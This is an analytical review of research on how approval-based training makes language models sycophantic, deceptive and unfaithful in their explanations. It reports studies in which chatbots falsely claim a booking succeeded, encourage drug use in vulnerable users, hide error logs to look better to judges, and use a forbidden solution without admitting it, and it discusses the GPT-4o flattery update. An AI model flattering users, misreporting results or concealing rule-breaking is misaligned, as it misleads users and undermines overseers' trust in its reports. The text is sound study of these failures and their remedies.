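Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes this more common. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let r be the answer's approval score. In an idealised version of training, the new generator's probability of giving an answer is the old probability multiplied by exp(βr) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The constant β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The main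 result is

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / average of exp(βr)

where the covariance and the average are over the starting generator's answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when answers that agree tend to have higher values of exp(βr).

For example, suppose the starting generator agrees with the false belief 40 per cent of the time, every answer that agrees scores 1, every correction scores 0, and β is 1. The new rate of agreement is

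0.4e / (0.4e + 0.6) = 64 per cent

If corrections scored 1 and agreement 0, the rate of agreement would fall to 20 per cent. Training makes whichever kind of answer scores higher more common. It has much less effect on a generator that rarely agrees to begin with. If a generator agreed only 2 per cent of the time, training with a score that favours agreement would raise that rate to only about 5 per cent.

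The score favours agreement if the judges did, but a simple majority of their choices doesn't settle the matter. What counts is the average of the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that judges prefer a particular agreeing answer to a particular correction. Suppose p is 60 per cent for nine corrections in ten, but one correction is so good that p is only 1 per cent. The average is

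0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.095

Judges prefer answers that agree with the user in most pairs, but answers that correct the user still score higher on average, so light training will make the generator less sycophantic. Strong training depends more on the few highest-scoring answers, so rare agreeing answers with extremely high scores can make the generator more sycophantic instead.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions and either added a user's wrong suggestion or had the user challenge a right answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

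The researchers then used best-of-n selection on answers that a generator wrote without such instructions. Sampling more answers made the selected one more sycophantic on prompts where the average score favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. Across all the prompts, a version trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the model it started from. These results support the mechanism, although the experiment used existing reward models and didn't trace their preferences back to particular judges.

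The same mathematics implies that developers could stop the increase by subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty exactly cancels the advantage of agreement, which is 1 point in the first example. Shapira and colleagues didn't test this. Developers would need software that recognises both the false belief and the agreement, and a generator could learn to agree in ways that the software misses.

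### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and had realized by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

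OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that users' ratings can favour more agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

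OpenAI's standard tests before release found no serious problem, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the users liked it. OpenAI calls this "the wrong call" and has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

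The case shows that users' approval of a real product can rise along with a fault the developers didn't want. The company changed several things together and published no version without only the reward based on thumbs ratings, so the case doesn't isolate that reward's effect. It also concerns flattery and agreement more than skilful arguments for wrong answers. People noticed the fault within days once enough of them were using the model.

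### Paid judges and users

Users and paid judges have different reasons to approve of an answer. A paid judge usually has instructions, may earn more for being right, and has no personal stake in the answer. A user may want comfort, or want to hear that a plan is good. Users know things about their own situation that a paid judge doesn't, but they may rate an answer before finding out whether the advice worked.

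Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that labels from people who wrote the prompt produce more sycophancy than labels from others. A person with a false belief will tend to pick the answer that agrees with it, whereas an independent judge may not share the belief. If they are right, the Chatbot Arena comparisons in the reading experiment carry this risk, because the voters had entered the prompts.

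In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what could happen if developers trained directly on users' ratings, with language models playing the users. Carroll also co-wrote the critique of the reading experiment, accepting there that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead but doubting how strongly that incentive affects training on paid judges' labels.

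In one test, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error. The simulated users who rated it couldn't see the error, just as the raters in the reading experiment lacked a key fact. They gave bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea.

In another test, users asked a chatbot for support with problems such as drug use. Even when only 2 per cent of users would reward it for encouraging the habit, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage it, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An average over all users would barely show this behaviour, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the chatbot's results on safety tests but removed little of the harmful behaviour.

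These results are a warning about what training can do, but they don't show how often it happens. The researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users gave ratings, and described the vulnerable ones in ways that hinted they were gullible. Vulnerable users might be harder to identify in real life.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Wen and colleagues had human judges but withheld the story from the approval model. Chandna and colleagues supplied the story but had no human judges. A decisive experiment would do both and change one thing at a time. Researchers could train five copies of the same generator on the reading questions:

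| Copy | What the generator reads | What its reward comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole story | An approval model that reads the whole story |
| 2 | The whole story | An approval model that doesn't see the story |
| 3 | Only the opening | An approval model that reads the whole story |
| 4 | Only the opening | An approval model that doesn't see the story |
| 5 | The whole story | The correct answers |

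New judges would assess answers from each copy and from the untrained generator, once with the whole story and once with only the opening. The main measure would be how often they accept wrong answers to questions that a generator got wrong both before and after training. The researchers should also report the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, because that is how often a reader would be misled. A smaller group of judges could have an hour per answer, to test whether more time removes the effect.

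To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in false acceptance from 45 to 55 per cent, researchers would need about 390 verdicts on wrong answers from each of the seven sets. They should mix in an equal number of right answers, so that judges can't do well by rejecting everything. That makes about 5,500 verdicts, or 270 hours at three minutes each, compared with 150 hours of human judging in the original study. The number needed would be somewhat higher, because verdicts from the same judge tend to be similar. Each copy would also need several training runs, in case one learns a habit such as always answering B.

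If false acceptance rose for copies 2 and 4 but not for copy 1, missing information would be the main cause, and developers could largely prevent the problem by giving the approval model that information. If false acceptance also rose clearly for copy 1, and more than for copy 5, training on approval would make wrong answers more convincing even when no information is missing.

Researchers could train a second pair of generators to compare the effects of users' and paid judges' choices. Users would write questions that reveal something they believe and choose between two answers to each. Paid judges would choose between the same answers, and each generator would train on one group's choices. If the generator trained on the users' choices agreed with false beliefs more often, the difference would have to come from who chose, since the questions and answers were identical.

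## What happens when judges cannot see how the answer was reached

Developers could fix the reading experiment by showing the approval model the story. They have no similar fix when training for faithfulness, because the text alone doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

A derivation can read the same whether a model worked the problem out or copied the solution from its prompt and wrote the steps afterwards. Training on approval therefore doesn't favour the model that worked the problem out, and it will favour copying if copying leads to the right answer more often.

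### Honest answers and believable answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a general form of this problem. In its example, an AI system protects a diamond by operating the many devices in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show under each plan. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out the plan whose footage looks best to them. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage would still look perfect.

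The predictor can predict that footage correctly only if its calculations represent the fact that someone will tamper with the camera. The developers could train another component, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

The reporter is trained on labelled answers, and people can reliably label only the plans they understand. The developers would therefore train it on simple plans, including clumsy tampering that anyone would notice, and hope that it also answered correctly about complicated ones. But at least two kinds of reporter would answer perfectly on the simple plans. A "direct translator" finds the diamond's location in the predictor's calculations and reports it. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the plan and the footage, and gives that as its answer.

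| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed in the vault | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief took it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief took it and fooled the camera | Gone | Safe | Safe |

If the training data contains only cases like the first two, both reporters have the same loss, so the labels don't favour the honest one. Adding cases like the third favours the human simulator, because the judge's label is wrong and only the simulator matches it. Suppose judges get 200 of 10,000 labels wrong, and each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 99 per cent. The average cross-entropy loss is 0.01 for the simulator and 0.10 for the direct translator. The gap would be the same with a million labels at the same error rate.

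Christiano and colleagues think it would be sensible for the developers to install more cameras. But they don't want to rely on this, since a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool all the cameras at once.

The bank could have the same problem if it trained its explanation generator on simple scoring rules. Anyone can see why a rule such as "refuse people who have missed a payment" led to a refusal, so the judges' labels would be right. One generator might learn to report the real reason, and another to give the reason a reader would believe. Both would get full marks on the simple rules. When the bank switched to its neural network, the first would cite the nurse's address and the second would cite her income.

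In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved two theorems about training with judges who cannot see how an answer was reached. They call an answer honest if the system itself considers it the most probable, whether or not it is true. The first theorem is that if the judges' mistakes during training follow a pattern a system can learn, any system that earns the highest possible reward will reproduce those mistakes, and so will be dishonest. The second is that if the judges make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce a system that predicts the judges' verdicts instead of an honest one.

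Their example is a model that learns from an engineer's labels to classify code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to answer either "Is this code correct?" or "Would the engineer call this code correct?" The answers differ only when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where people would most want the model's help.

The second theorem shows that the failure is possible, not that it is likely. It also applies only to training methods that do not favour one system over another when both perform equally well. A method that examined a model's internal calculations, or made honest answers easier to learn, could avoid the failure. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to make training favour the direct translator, but for each one they found a plausible case in which it would fail.

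A more recent proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), tries to make use of the differences between good and bad judges. A language model is trained with oversight of varying quality and told how good the oversight is. This rewards the model for learning how better information changes a verdict. After training, developers ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. But no ideal evaluator labelled any of the training data, so developers still have to hope that the model extends the pattern correctly.

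### Judges who see part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what training rewards when judges see only part of what a system did. The judge forms a belief about the rest, estimates how good each of two outcomes was and chooses between them using the same formula as in the backflip experiment. Training then favours the behaviour that looks best to the judge, which may not be the best behaviour.

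Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, by comparing the trained system with one that behaves in the best possible way:

- Deceptive inflation means that the judge overestimates the trained system's results more, on average, and that the system looks better to the judge as a result.
- Overjustification means that the judge underestimates the trained system's results less, but that the system achieves this by doing something that makes the real results worse.

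For example, an assistant has to install software, and the judge reads only the log. The installation works half the time. The assistant can switch off error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves the same empty log as no attempt. In this illustration, a success is worth 6 points, a failure with visible errors −5, a failure with hidden errors −6 because it is harder to repair, and no attempt 0. The judge thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an empty log came from a failed attempt, and so values it at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2 points.

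| What the assistant does | Real average value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Doesn't try | 0.0 | −1.2 |

Training on this judge's choices would teach the assistant to hide errors, a form of deceptive inflation. To prevent this, a judge would have to be more suspicious and assume that an empty log hides a failure more than 83 per cent of the time. When Lang and colleagues simulated their own version of this example, the assistant switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

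Suspicion can cause the opposite failure. Some software prints nothing when it installs successfully, so a judge who distrusts an empty log will mark down a success. The assistant then learns to print long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly hour with an adviser proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

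They proved that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever the behaviour that looks best isn't really the best, and the best behaviour doesn't look best. The proof is short. Let J be a system's real average value and J_obs its average value to the judge. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The trained system has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best possible system, so the left side is larger. The right side must be larger too, so E⁺ is higher (deceptive inflation), E⁻ is lower (overjustification), or both. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees.

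Training could in principle correct for a judge's limited view if developers knew exactly what the judge believed on seeing each log. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations, and the assistant learned the best behaviour in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. The correction can't always work, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off errors. Developers can therefore infer only an average value for the two cases from the judge's choices. Even with unlimited comparisons, they couldn't learn how much the judge cares whether errors were switched off.

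### A solution the model was told not to use

The judge in the last example could ask for a fuller log, but in an experiment by Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (*Truthful or Fabricated?*, 2025), the reward model had everything the generator wrote and still lacked the fact it needed.

The researchers gave Llama 3.1, a small language model, multiple-choice algebra problems together with a "math book" that contained the solution. The prompt included the instruction "Do not use the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The model had to explain its reasoning and then answer. To measure how much the model relied on the solution, the researchers ran the same problems again but replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem.

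In a second task, the model chose a pronoun to complete a sentence. In one example, a client hears a good review of a toolmaker's work, and the model has to choose "his" or "her" to refer to the toolmaker. The prompt asked the model not to rely on stereotypes about who does which job. For the comparison, the researchers replaced the profession with a neutral word such as "person".

They then used two publicly available reward models to choose among the answers. In a preliminary test on the algebra problems, the larger one gave correct answers high scores, but lower ones if the explanation mentioned using the forbidden solution. There was no such penalty when the prompt left out the instruction not to use it. The penalty was therefore sensible, but the reward model couldn't detect when a model broke the rule without mentioning it.

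The next table shows what happened when the larger reward model picked the best of 16 answers. The "cue" is the solution in the maths task and the profession in the gender task. The figures are the percentage of answers that were correct in the maths task and stereotyped in the gender task.

| Task and selection | With the cue | Without the cue | Difference | Explanation mentions the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
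| Maths, one answer | 75.2% | 56.4% | 18.8 points | 2.7% |
| Maths, best of 16 | 93.6% | 78.6% | 15.0 points | 1.7% |
| Gender, one answer | 56.7% | 49.1% | 7.6 points | 23.3% |
| Gender, best of 16 | 72.4% | 51.5% | 20.9 points | 30.3% |

In the maths task, accuracy rose after selection by 18.4 points when the model had a solution to copy and by 22.2 points when it did not. Ferreira and colleagues take the first gain as a sign that selection favours concealed cheating, because the explanations mentioned the solution even less often than before. However, the larger gain without a solution suggests that most or all of the improvement could have come from picking better reasoning. The gap between the two conditions shrank, perhaps partly because accuracy with the solution reached 93.6 per cent, which left little room for improvement. The figures do show that the model relied on the solution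 and hardly ever mentioned it, both before and after selection.

The gender task is better evidence that selection made things worse. The profession's effect on the answers nearly tripled, while mentions of it rose by only 7 points. But those mentions are hard to count. The larger language model used to find them agreed with the researchers' labels on 79 per cent of a sample from this task, compared with 95 per cent in the maths task, and most of its mistakes were counting mentions that weren't there.

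### Training on the same scores

Ferreira and colleagues also trained the model on the reward models' preferences. For each prompt, the model wrote ten answers, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. They then trained the model directly on these pairs, without reinforcement learning.

Eight comparisons of the trained and untrained models covered both tasks, both reward models and two ways of generating answers. In seven, training widened the gap between answers with and without the cue, while mentions of the cue either grew more slowly than the gap or became rarer. In the most striking case, the gap in the gender task grew from 4.8 to 17.6 points. The exception was also in the gender task, with the smaller reward model. An even smaller version of Llama showed the same pattern in seven of eight comparisons.

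A second measure, applied to each question separately, counted an explanation as unfaithful if it did not mention the cue even though the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when the cue was present. In the maths task, training raised the share of unfaithful explanations in all four comparisons, in one of them from 27.2 to 33.9 per cent. In the gender task, the share rose from 14.1 to 25.0 per cent with the larger reward model but fell to 9.8 per cent with the smaller one, so the effect evidently depends on the reward model's preferences.

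This measure also rose steadily without any training as the reward models selected from more answers. That result is weaker, because the researchers compared the best of up to 16 answers with a randomly chosen answer from the run without the cue. Selecting better answers would raise the count even if the model never used the solution.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every unmentioned cue as a sign of unfaithfulness, because an explanation has to leave things out and can be incomplete without being false. They gave three small models hints such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. Where a hint changed the answer, at least 80 per cent of the explanations failed to mention it. But when one model wrote 16 explanations for an answer that the professor's opinion had changed, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor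 was almost 90 per cent. For the other two models the chance stayed below 50 per cent, and when the hint was hidden formatting, extra attempts hardly made a mention more likely.

The objection is a good reason not to call every explanation that omits the cue a fabrication. It matters less when the prompt forbids using the cue, because a reader who wants to know whether the model followed the rule is misled either way. Selection by a reward model could also undo the benefit of extra attempts. If one explanation in 16 mentions that the model used the solution, a reward model that penalises such mentions will tend to pick one of the other 15.

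### Telling the reward model what the rerun showed

Ferreira and colleagues address this problem by showing the reward model when the cue changed the answer. They run each question again without the cue, and if the answer changes, they add a sentence to the original response before the reward model scores it. For the maths task, the sentence is "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The reward model needs no new training, because it already penalises such admissions. This method still relies on the reward model's scores, whereas training directly on counterfactual tests rewards a model for mentioning what changed its answer.

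The researchers tried two versions. The simple one adds the sentence whenever the two answers differ. The stricter one adds it only if the original answer was correct (or, in the gender task, stereotyped) and the new one isn't, so it requires the developers to know which answer the cue points to. The table shows the results of selecting the best of 16 answers with the larger reward model.

| What the reward model reads | Maths, correct | Gender, stereotyped |
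|---|---|---|
| The response alone | 93.6% | 72.4% |
| The response, with the simple version's sentence | 92.3% | 65.7% |
| The response, with the stricter version's sentence | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The response alone, after removing the cue from the prompt | 78.6% | 51.5% |

If the remedy worked perfectly, the model would do no better with the solution than without it, and the profession would have no effect. The simple version closed 9 per cent of the gap in the maths task and 32 per cent in the gender task, while the stricter one closed 41 and 71 per cent. Adding the sentence to every response had little effect, so the improvement came from the information and not just the wording.

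However, the selected explanations did not become more open. With the stricter version, 1.8 per cent of them mentioned the solution in the maths task, compared with 1.7 per cent before, and mentions fell slightly in the gender task. This makes sense, because the researchers added the sentence whether or not the explanation had already admitted using the cue. The model would lose points either way, so the remedy discourages breaking the rule but does not directly reward admitting it.

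The results were less consistent when the researchers used the remedy in training. In the gender task, the simple version narrowed the gap by an average of 7.8 points and the stricter one by 6.9. In the maths task, the stricter version narrowed it by only 2.4 points, and the simple one hardly at all. Mentions of the cue were usually more common than after ordinary training. On a question-by-question measure, the share of unfaithful explanations fell in 14 of 16 comparisons.

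Part of the difficulty is that a single rerun is an unreliable test. Suppose a model never looks at the solution and can solve a problem half the time. The rerun will fail after half of its correct answers, and the reward model will be wrongly told that the model cheated. A model that copies the solution to a problem it could always have solved will never be caught, because the rerun will always succeed. Using several reruns would reduce the false accusations but would still miss this kind of copying.

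The most serious limit is that developers have to know the cue in advance. Ferreira and colleagues put the solution in the prompt themselves, so they knew what to remove and what the added sentence should say. The bank is also in a fairly good position, because a loan application has a fixed list of entries that the bank could change one at a time. But almost anything in an ordinary prompt could influence an answer, including the order of the options or a remark that nobody thought important. The researchers suggest having a language model search prompts for a list of forbidden influences and rewrite the prompts to remove them. Someone would still have to write the list, and some influences are hard to remove without changing the question.

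The evidence also comes from only two tasks and two small generators. As a first test of whether the benefit carries over, the researchers gave models trained on the maths task 300 questions about software. The stricter version reduced reliance on the solution relative to ordinary training in three of four comparisons, and the simple version did so in two. All of these reductions were under 3 points, and mentions of the solution hardly changed.

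### Leaving explanations out of the reward

Another proposal is to stop rewarding the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that if only the final answer is rewarded, the reasoning is under no direct pressure to look good. It may then contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to break a rule, and a person or another model can look for them. But developers can't then reward valid steps or clear writing, which might have made the model safer or helped with tasks whose results are hard to judge, and the reasoning may become harder to read as training continues. Leaving the reasoning unscored doesn't guarantee that it is faithful either, since a model can do some of its work without writing it down. Rewarding answers can also change the reasoning indirectly, because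 the same network writes both. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how informative the reasoning remains and weighing any loss against the benefits of training on it.
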